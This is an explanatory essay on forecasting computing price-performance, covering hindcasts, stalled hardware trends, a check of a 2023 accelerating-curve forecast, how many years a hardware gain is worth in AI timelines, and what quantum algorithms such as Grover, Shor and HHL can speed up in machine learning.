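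The more serious problem is that nearly every series follows a single product. The data include transistors, DRAM and hard disks, but no series that runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to chips. The hindcasts show that a technology's past is a decent guide to its own future, but not whether its successor will follow the same trend. DNA sequencing is a partial exception, because laboratories switched to a new generation of machines around 2008. Its *K* is 0.83, more than twice that of any other improving technology in the set. Faster-improving technologies tend to be more volatile anyway, so the switch may not explain all of the difference, but the case suggests that a change of machine can produce much larger surprises than ordinary progress does.

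Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a similar test to see whether cost tracks time or cumulative production. They used six formulas to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with a simple exponential in time close behind. A formula by Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

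The two laws nearly tie for a simple reason, which the engineer Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r* and cost follows Wright's law, cost falls at the constant rate *w* × *r*, and the two laws give the same forecast. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the data contain few episodes that could show which law forecasts better. The arrival of a new kind of computer, with production starting from nothing, would be such an episode, as would a government suddenly buying ten times as many chips.

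### Trends that slowed or stopped

Muehlhauser and Rieber collected several counterexamples to Kurzweil's claim in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology" was growing exponentially.

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, stalled in 2004 because of physical limits, so a forecaster who had extrapolated it would have been badly wrong. Manufacturers kept computations per dollar on trend by putting several processors on each chip. This fits the demand explanation quite well, since buyers wanted more computing for their money and manufacturers found another way to supply it when they could no longer raise clock speed.

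Memory slowed more gradually. For about 20 years, the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years, or 59% a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or 41% a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or 19% a year. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar also slowed. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory that sits close to the processor, fell steeply in the 1980s and much more slowly afterwards. These slowdowns happened in a mature technology despite enormous demand and rising production, so demand and production experience were not enough to maintain the old rate.

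The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat until the end of Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, around 2014. Companies such as the storage provider Backblaze had set their prices assuming that disks would keep getting cheaper, and struggled when they didn't. For those few years at least, disk prices behaved like a random walk, with no sign of a return to the earlier trend.

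The examples are especially relevant to AI forecasts because an AI chip needs memory as well as arithmetic. Even if a forecast of operations per dollar is right, the cost of a complete training system can fall more slowly than the cost of arithmetic.

### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the choice of evidence

The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 and 2003 that computing had not followed exponential trends. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil had used could never have existed. One was a machine at MIT in 1967 that ran 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought, ran a billion instructions per second and cost $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

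Muehlhauser and Rieber think Tuomi and Kurzweil were talking past each other. Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth with a constant doubling time, and never argued that progress was linear, while Kurzweil used it loosely, to mean very fast growth.

Kurzweil's example does show that growth was very fast. If the MIT machine cost $3 million, computing per dollar improved six-million-fold in about 35 years, doubling every 19 months on average. But comparing two machines gives only an average, which could reflect steady growth or 20 slow years followed by 15 very fast ones. Extrapolating the trend assumes that the doubling time was stable, so Tuomi's stricter usage is the relevant one for that purpose.

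Kurzweil's chart also relies on hindsight. It consists of famous machines, which became famous largely because they beat their rivals, and his five technologies are the ones that won. Someone drawing up the list in advance would have had to include candidates that failed. A quarter of a century after Kurzweil listed possible successors to the flat silicon chip, AI developers still train their models on silicon transistors. This doesn't refute him, because silicon lasted, but it means there has been no new case since 2001 of one technology replacing another.

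That leaves very few cases to learn from. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The two changes that stayed near the trend, to transistors and then to chips, give 3/4. Counting all four changes among Kurzweil's five technologies would give 5/6, but that would count the break from the trend at vacuum tubes as a success. The rule also assumes that nobody picked the cases for having succeeded. A forecaster might reasonably think that a successor to silicon would probably keep up the pace, but the record does not justify near-certainty.

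### A forecast from 2023

One forecast based on the long curve can now be checked. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, extended Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and fitted an accelerating curve to it. On that curve, computing per dollar was doubling every 0.93 years and would increase roughly 1,000-fold by 2030. The post's estimate for an ordinary exponential was only about tenfold.

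The post was partly a reply to researchers who had measured slower progress. AI Impacts, for example, had found that computing per dollar grew more slowly in the years to 2017 than the previous quarter-century's average of tenfold every four years. The post used the S-curve argument to reply that a study of recent graphics chips covers only one technology as its progress flattens, while the long curve includes the successor that will restore the pace. Its author didn't know what that successor would be, but did not want to "bet against a curve that has held up for 123 years".

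The thousandfold figure is higher than the fitted curve implies. Doubling every 0.93 years gives about a 180-fold gain in seven years, or about 230-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking at the rate in Kurzweil's formula. A thousandfold gain would require doubling every eight and a half months. The author said in the comments that the fit was "eyeballed", that the thousandfold figure was a rough reading of the chart, and that anything below a hundredfold would be a surprise.

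The starting point was also low. Kurzweil's published formula implies that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. The post's best-value graphics card, a $270 AMD model, delivered about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is less than a hundredth as much, and inflation since 2000 accounts for less than a factor of two.

Epoch AI's series on AI chips, which starts in the same year as the forecast, shows performance per dollar rising 2.5-fold, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. Doubling every 0.93 years would have produced a nearly eightfold rise. The measured doubling time is about 1.7 years, and even at the top of the 90% range for growth, 66% a year, it would be 1.4 years. In a November update, Epoch AI (2026) keeps the same growth rate and adds that gains arrive in spurts as buyers move to each new generation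 of chips. To reach 1,000-fold by the end of 2030, performance per dollar would have had to more than triple every year from the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's measure differs from the post's, in some ways by a lot. Epoch AI averages over all the AI chips customers bought in a quarter, so expensive data-centre chips dominate. The post's measure is based on the best bargain on the market, which is usually a cheaper and less powerful product.

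A count of operations also depends on precision, the length of the numbers used. Chips can multiply short numbers faster than long ones, and AI developers have moved to shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit doubles a plain count of operations on the same chip. Epoch AI's bit-operations account for the length of the numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps the comparison consistent over time but leaves out the faster formats that newer chips offer.

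A chip's rated speed also depends on which of its units one counts. The post's table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card at 83 trillion operations per second. A commenter on the post pointed out that this is the card's general-purpose speed, and that its specialised matrix units can perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The second figure is eight times the first, a difference as large as the whole gain the forecast predicted up to the end of 2025. A series that mixes the two kinds of figure can therefore badly distort the growth rate.

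Another commenter argued that shortages had pushed profit margins on Nvidia's chips to a reported 80–90%, and that normal competition would therefore cut the cost of computing about tenfold. A former chip designer replied that those margins left out testing, packaging and research. AMD, which made the post's best-value card, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue, so it had little room to cut prices. High margins may have held back the measured gains on Nvidia's chips, but they cannot justify a forecast that started from an AMD card.

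The same chip designer offered a check closer to the post's own measure, using a list of the cheapest hardware available at each date, with the post's AMD card as the latest entry. Successive hundredfold gains took six years (1997 to 2003), nine years (2003 to 2012) and eleven years (2012 to 2023), which correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Kurzweil's formula requires the doubling time to shrink, but on this evidence it nearly doubled. Although the list is informal and has only four points, it agrees with Epoch AI's more careful figure for the years since.

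The forecast is for 2030, so it can't formally fail in 2026, and it could still come true if a new technology arrived and spread within a few years. But the post also argued that a plain exponential forecast made at any time in the past century would have been too pessimistic, and the accurate forecast from Nordhaus's post-war rate is a counterexample.

### What can be forecast without knowing the successor

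Computing per dollar is the safest hardware quantity to extrapolate, because manufacturers can improve it in many ways and can switch when one fails. Clock speed, memory per chip and disk prices each depend on a particular component, and each departed from its trend while computing per dollar kept improving. Even so, the evidence supports roughly constant growth at the rate of recent decades much better than it supports accelerating growth.

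The amount of history matters almost as much as the choice of quantity. If a forecaster looks ten years ahead using only the three years since 2023, τ = 10 and *m* = 3 in Farmer and Lafond's formula, so the term for a misjudged slope (33) is more than three times the term for future shocks (10). With 30 years of history, the slope term falls to about 3. Farmer and Lafond also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they could properly test. They caution that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, because computing has accelerated over the long run.

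A forecaster can therefore project computing per dollar about ten years ahead without naming the next technology, provided that silicon keeps improving for most of that time and the forecast allows for an error of roughly a factor of ten in either direction. Over 20 years or more, the result depends increasingly on whether a successor to silicon arrives, which the hindcasts do little to predict. A forecast that far ahead should put most of its probability on continued growth and a substantial share on a gap of years between technologies.

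A new kind of machine may also have no clear place on the curve. Farmer and Lafond describe finding units that keep their meaning over time as a problem throughout technological forecasting. Nordhaus could put graphics chips and vacuum-tube computers on one scale because both do arithmetic. A step on a quantum computer is a different kind of operation. It can replace an enormous number of a chip's multiplications in some calculations and none in others, so its price-performance has no single value until someone specifies the task.

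## How many years a hardware gain is worth in AI forecasts

A machine that did all the arithmetic in AI training at a tenth of today's cost would bring AI milestones forward, but probably by less than most people would guess. The size of the shift depends on how fast effective compute would have grown without it.

### The present sources of growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These estimates come from different data but agree well, since multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth in compute a year.

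The yearly gain in chip price-performance averages 49%, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI finds that price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then grew at an annual rate of roughly 100% as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300, which reached the market in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

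Better price-performance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.25, where ln is the natural logarithm), and higher spending for the rest. An earlier Epoch AI breakdown counted chips instead of dollars. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold, which gives chip speed a similar share of 27%. But speed per chip isn't the same as speed per dollar, because chip prices also change. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much.

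Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. That may exaggerate progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

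The table shows how much this uncertainty matters if training compute grows fivefold a year and chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from chip price-performance | Share from spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 10% | 31% | 59% |
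| 50× | 250× | 7% | 22% | 71% |

Chip price-performance is the smallest of the three sources in every row.

### From a gain to a number of years

Suppose effective compute is *E* today, multiplies by *G* every year, and has to reach a level *T* for some milestone. The wait in years is

*t* = ln(*T* ÷ *E*) ÷ ln *G*

A new machine that multiplies effective compute by *k* raises the starting level from *E* to *kE*. The wait becomes ln(*T* ÷ *kE*) ÷ ln *G*, which is shorter by

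years gained = ln *k* ÷ ln *G*

*T* has dropped out, which is why a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount.

A cautious baseline is fourfold yearly growth in training compute (the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval) and threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. *G* is then 12, and a tenfold gain is worth 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The next table gives the years gained for this and other growth rates.

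| What is growing | *G* | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, faster estimates (compute 5×, algorithms 10×) | 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Effective compute, cautious baseline (compute 4×, algorithms 3×) | 12 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Effective compute, slower spending (compute 2.5×, algorithms 3×) | 7.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Effective compute, flat spending (compute 1.49×, algorithms 3×) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
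| Chip price-performance alone | 1.49 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

The bottom row shows why a hardware breakthrough can sound more important for AI than it is. A chip company with a tenfold better product would be nearly six years ahead of its rivals. But an AI developer who bought that product would gain only 11 months, because higher spending and better methods would otherwise have delivered the same effective compute in that time.

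Very large gains are also worth fewer years than their size suggests, because each extra factor of ten is worth the same amount of time. At *G* = 12, a gain of about two and a half orders of magnitude, as large as the jump from relays to vacuum tubes, would be worth about 2.3 years.

Errors in the assumed chip trend can be converted into time in the same way. If price-performance grows at 6% a year instead of 49% for eighteen months, it ends up 40% lower than expected, which delays a milestone by about two and a half months. The difference between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval, 36% and 66% a year, changes the date of a milestone one year away by about a month, and one ten years away by about ten months.

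### What the new machine has to do

The formula compares the new machine with the chips on sale when it arrives. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much computing in five years and 54 times as much in ten. A machine ten times as good as today's chips that takes five years to arrive will be only 1.4 times as good as the chips then on sale, a gain worth about six weeks. If it takes six years, ordinary chips will already be better. A machine a thousand times as good as today's chips that takes ten years will be about 19 times as good as the chips then on sale, a gain worth 14 months. To that extent, the continuity claim is right that the curve already includes part of any breakthrough.

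The gain also has to reach the whole workload. If a machine cuts only a share *f* of the cost, by a factor of *k*, the overall gain is

1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*]

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A thousandfold gain on half the cost gives an overall gain of just under twofold, which is worth about three months at *G* = 12. A thousandfold gain on 90% of the cost is worth slightly less than a tenfold gain on all of it.

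Much of the cost of AI computing has little to do with arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips. If the other components became free, the total would fall by 37%, which is a 1.6-fold gain, worth about two months. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, and the rest goes on items such as buildings and power. Even free servers would therefore give only a 2.5-fold gain, worth about four months. A new machine could do better if it also needed less memory or electricity, so anyone who claims a large gain should specify which of these costs it would cut.

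Rated chip speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The value of a new machine depends on how much useful work it does, and the number of operations it performs is a poor measure of that.

Finally, the formula assumes that the new machine leaves spending and algorithmic progress unchanged. Developers might cut their budgets if the same computing cost less, which would cancel part of the gain. But cheaper computing would also let researchers run more experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which computing for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally. In such a model, ten times as much computing would at first make researchers find improvements about three times as fast (the square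 root of ten). The effect would fade as the easier ideas ran out, but until then the hardware would be worth more than the formula implies.

### If spending slows

Spending growth is the part of the baseline least likely to last. Epoch AI's financial data show that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing budget is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

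The leading developers have increased their computing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, has the leading company's computing growing 3.4-fold a year. Growth in the world's stock of AI computing accounts for a factor of 2.25, and the company's rising share of that stock accounts for a factor of 1.5. Companies can't increase their share forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples, and within five years they hold about 80%. For their supply to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with chips improving at the current rate.

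Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but this would strain budgets further.

In the slower-spending row of the table, a developer's training compute grows only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips, now about 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold hardware gain is then worth 14 months instead of 11. If spending stops growing, better chips are the only source of growth in training compute, and the same gain is worth 18 months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. If that progress fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, *G* would be 2.2 and a tenfold gain would be worth nearly three years.

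Slower spending also delays the milestones. A milestone that requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute is 2.8 years away at *G* = 12 and 4.6 years away at *G* = 4.5. New hardware therefore saves the most time when AI progress has been slow, and slow progress also gives the hardware more time to arrive before the milestone is reached.

### How forecasts use hardware trends

Hardware prices mattered a great deal in Cotra's 2020 report, which assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years. An Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 later found a doubling time of 2.46 years.

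Over the 30 years between the report and its median date of 2050, doubling every 2.5 years produces a 4,000-fold gain. Doubling every 1.7 years, as AI chips have done since 2023, would produce a 200,000-fold gain. Over such a long period, a forecaster had to predict hardware trends, and a new computing technology had decades to arrive.

Later models kept hardware as an input but added ways for AI to speed up its own development. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), AI systems take over parts of AI research. In *GATE*, automation also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence, and *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected,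 and with updated figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In most simulations from the AI Futures Project's model, software accounts for more than half of the progress. The model doesn't include AI systems helping to design and manufacture better chips. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gives this omission as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the model predicts once AI has automated coding.

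By August 2026 the same group had a simple forecasting method that doesn't use hardware data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes them twice as fast today and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could do all the coding. The speed-up minus one doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Cheaper chips presumably help to sustain the trend, but the forecaster doesn't need to know their price.

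The group shortened its timelines sharply in November. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast.

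All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple methods extrapolate measures such as the quality of AI systems' research judgement and the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic, and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

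Cotra now also sees software as the main source of the acceleration. Training compute hasn't sped up in the same way, so Cotra reasons that algorithmic efficiency must be growing perhaps two and a half to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Doubling the pace of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, would raise *G* from 12 to 144, so a tenfold hardware gain would be worth less than six months.

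Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. The METR estimate covers a single company, and the published version omits most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress.

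### A machine that takes ten years to arrive

New hardware can reach data centres quickly if it closely resembles the old. Blackwell chips, which came from the dominant supplier and ran existing software, rose from about 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly 80% a year later, according to Epoch AI's sales data. A new kind of machine would need its own factories and software, and possibly new buildings. Even a conventional gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

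Suppose such a machine, quantum or otherwise, reaches data centres at the end of 2036 and is ten times as good as the chips of that time. Any milestone due before then still arrives on its original date. One due six months later can arrive at most six months early, because it can't come before the machine does. Only milestones due in late 2037 or later can arrive the full 11 months early.

The machine therefore can't change a forecast that AI will automate its own research in 2027 or 2028. It could still affect the later part of a probability distribution, where forecasters who roughly agree on the near term can differ widely. These are the dates that Lifland and colleagues gave in August for AI that can do all of a leading company's coding.

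| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A machine that arrives at the end of 2036 could only make a difference in cases where the forecast AI milestone comes after that date. Those cases make up less than 10% of Kokotajlo's distribution and between 10% and 50% of the other two. If the figure for Lifland were 25%, and the machine saved two years in each of those cases, Lifland's average date would be six months earlier, but the median would stay at January 2030.

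How much time the machine saved would depend on why AI was late. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause or a collapse in investment could delay milestones past 2036. If spending were still low when the machine arrived, a tenfold gain could save a year and a half or more. But the delay might have little to do with computing. Kokotajlo considers it plausible that current methods are limited by how poorly AI systems learn from experience after training, or by how much data they need, and Lifland worries about a shortage of suitable data. More computing might help researchers get around those problems, but a forecaster couldn't use the formula to estimate how many years it would save.

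## What quantum algorithms can speed up in machine learning

A quantum computer saves steps only where someone has found an algorithm that exploits quantum effects. For everything else, a classical (non-quantum) computer is cheaper and works just as well. The effect of quantum computing on AI timelines therefore depends on which parts of machine learning these algorithms can speed up. So far, they can speed up very little of what goes into training a language model.

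### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squares of the amplitudes, and ends the superposition. A group of *n* qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^*n* possible strings of zeros and ones, so 50 qubits have about a quadrillion amplitudes.

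Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out, an effect called interference. One common operation turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into an equal superposition, in which both amplitudes are about 0.71. Measuring it then gives a random bit. But if the computer applies the same operation again before measuring, the qubit is certain to be 0, whereas a second coin flip could never undo the randomness of the first. The two contributions to the outcome 1 are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two contributions to the outcome 0 add up to 1.

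A quantum computer can run a calculation on a superposition of all the candidate answers, which popular accounts often describe as trying every answer at once. But measuring the result gives one candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. A useful algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the wrong answers mostly cancel, and for most problems nobody knows how to do that.

A developer also can't use the quadrillion amplitudes as a huge memory. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, cites Holevo's theorem, a 1973 result. The theorem shows that measuring *n* qubits yields only about *n* ordinary bits, however much information goes into their amplitudes.

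### Searching and factoring

To find one particular item in an unordered list of a million, a classical computer has to check half a million items on average. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes on all the items. In each round it flips the sign of the target's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the target's amplitude a little larger and the others a little smaller. After about 785 rounds, a measurement almost always gives the target. The number of rounds grows with the square root of the list's length, which is a quadratic speedup. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can solve this problem much faster.

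A quadratic speedup is little use for training a neural network by brute force. Even a tiny network with 1,000 weights, each limited to two values, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Grover's algorithm would cut the search to about 2⁵⁰⁰ rounds, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰. Developers avoid this search by calculating which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and they adjust billions of weights at a time. Grover's algorithm could still help with smaller search problems inside an AI system, but error correction makes quantum steps slow, so those problems would still have to be very large for it to run faster than a classical computer.

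Shor's algorithm for factoring gives a much bigger speedup because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half that period gives 7², or 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

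For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can put the remainders in superposition and apply a Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer a few hours. Researchers call this an exponential speedup because the advantage over known classical methods keeps multiplying as the problem grows.

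### Solving linear equations

Machine learning uses a lot of linear algebra. Fitting a straight line to data, for instance, means solving a system of equations *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known table of numbers, *b* is a known list and *x* is the unknown list. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for this problem, now known as HHL, which appeared to be exponentially faster than any classical method. Many later proposals for quantum machine learning build on it.

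HHL first prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of *b*. This list is a mixture of eigenvectors, which are directions that *A* only stretches or shrinks. The computer applies an operation based on *A* that rotates each component at a speed set by its stretch factor. It reads off the factors within the superposition and divides each component by its factor, which undoes the effect of *A*. The amplitudes of the final state are the entries of *x*.

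The number of steps is roughly

log(*n*) × κ × *s* ÷ ε

where *n* is the number of equations, *s* is the number of nonzero entries in each row of *A*, and ε is the error the user will accept. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained how this speedup can disappear in *Read the fine print*, a 2015 essay in *Nature Physics*. For example, if the computer has to load the entries of *b* one at a time, that takes *n* steps, and the exponential saving is lost before the calculation starts.

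The table *A* also has to be sparse (mostly zeros) or have some other convenient form, and the computer needs a fast way to find the nonzero entries. The weight matrices in language models are mostly dense. Even a sparse table can have a large condition number, which makes some components of the answer very sensitive to small errors, so the algorithm needs more steps to get them right.

The last obstacle is reading the answer. HHL produces a quantum state, and each measurement reveals only a little about it. A user can get one overall property of *x*, such as how closely it matches another list, with a modest number of repetitions. Finding a particular entry generally takes about *n* repetitions.

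The table below applies the formula, ignoring constant factors, to an invented system of a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and an acceptable error of 1%. A classical computer would need about 10 billion steps just to read the nonzero entries once.

| Situation | Approximate number of quantum steps |
|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 3 million |
| The computer has to load *A* and *b* entry by entry | 11 billion |
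| The condition number is 1 million | 30 billion |
| The user needs every entry of *x* | 3 million billion |

In the best case, HHL needs over 3,000 times fewer steps than the classical computer needs to read the data. Any one of the conditions in the other rows is enough to eliminate this advantage.

Training a language model has several of these problems at once. The data are enormous and classical, the matrices are dense, and the developer needs all of the weights at the end. Training also isn't a matter of solving a linear system, although parts of the calculation are linear.

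Aaronson knew of only one attempt to work through an application from start to finish, a calculation of how radio waves scatter off smooth objects. The objects' shapes have simple descriptions, so the computer could calculate the entries of *A* and *b* as needed instead of loading them. But the researchers couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method for the same restricted problem. HHL can give exponential speedups in principle, since Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd showed that any quantum algorithm, including Shor's, can be rewritten as a linear system for HHL to solve. But these systems are very artificial, and the speedup comes from the algorithm encoded in them.

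### QRAM and Tang's classical algorithms

The usual proposed solution to the loading problem is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would store ordinary data and let a quantum computer read all of it in superposition in very few steps. How to build QRAM is still an open problem, according to *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in December 2026.

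Aaronson points out that a working QRAM would also have to be "passive", with no separate processor for each stored number. If it needed those processors, someone could use them as an ordinary parallel computer and solve the linear system in about log² *n* steps without a quantum computer.

Spiropulu and Neven illustrate the possible saving. If a network has *n* weights and the developer trains it on about *n* examples, going through them *t* times, classical training takes about *t* × *n*² operations. With QRAM, a proposed quantum algorithm for certain wide and deep networks would need about *n* + *t* × log(*n*), where the first term is for loading the data once. If *n* is a trillion, one pass through the data falls from 10²⁴ operations to about 10¹². The quantum formula leaves out the work of reading out a trillion weights, but even repeating the quantum step a trillion times would take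 far fewer than 10²⁴ operations. A saving of that size would certainly change AI timelines, but it depends on an algorithm that covers only some kinds of network and on hardware that, as Spiropulu and Neven say, nobody knows how to build at a reasonable cost.

Even a perfect QRAM wouldn't guarantee an exponential advantage, because a similar memory also helps classical computers. Suppose *u* and *v* are lists of a billion numbers, scaled so that the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, and we want the sum of the products *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, which measures how similar the lists are. A quantum computer can estimate this sum to within 0.01 in roughly 100 steps, multiplied by a small factor that depends on the length of the lists.

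A classical computer can do the following instead:

1. Pick a position *i* at random, with probability *u*ᵢ².
2. Write down *v*ᵢ ÷ *u*ᵢ.
3. Repeat, and take the average.

The average converges on the right answer. After *m* picks, its typical error is at most 1 ÷ √*m*, however long the lists are, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 picks. This method reduces the quantum computer's advantage from exponential to quadratic.

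The computer scientist Ewin Tang used this kind of sampling to match quantum algorithms that had looked exponentially faster, beginning with one for recommending products to customers. Researchers call this dequantization. The quantum algorithms start with their data already in a quantum state, so Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019) makes the comparison fair by giving the classical algorithms a comparable advantage. Their data is stored so that they can quickly pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely.

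Tang's methods work when the data are "low-rank", meaning that a few underlying patterns explain most of the entries. Film ratings are an example, because a few shared tastes account for much of what people like. Acampora and colleagues conclude that the exponential advantage is gone for such problems, though smaller quantum speedups may remain because the classical methods can be slow in practice. Exponential speedups are still possible for large, sparse tables that are not low-rank and have a small condition number. Nobody knows whether practical learning problems with easily loaded data have these properties.

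### Quantum neural networks

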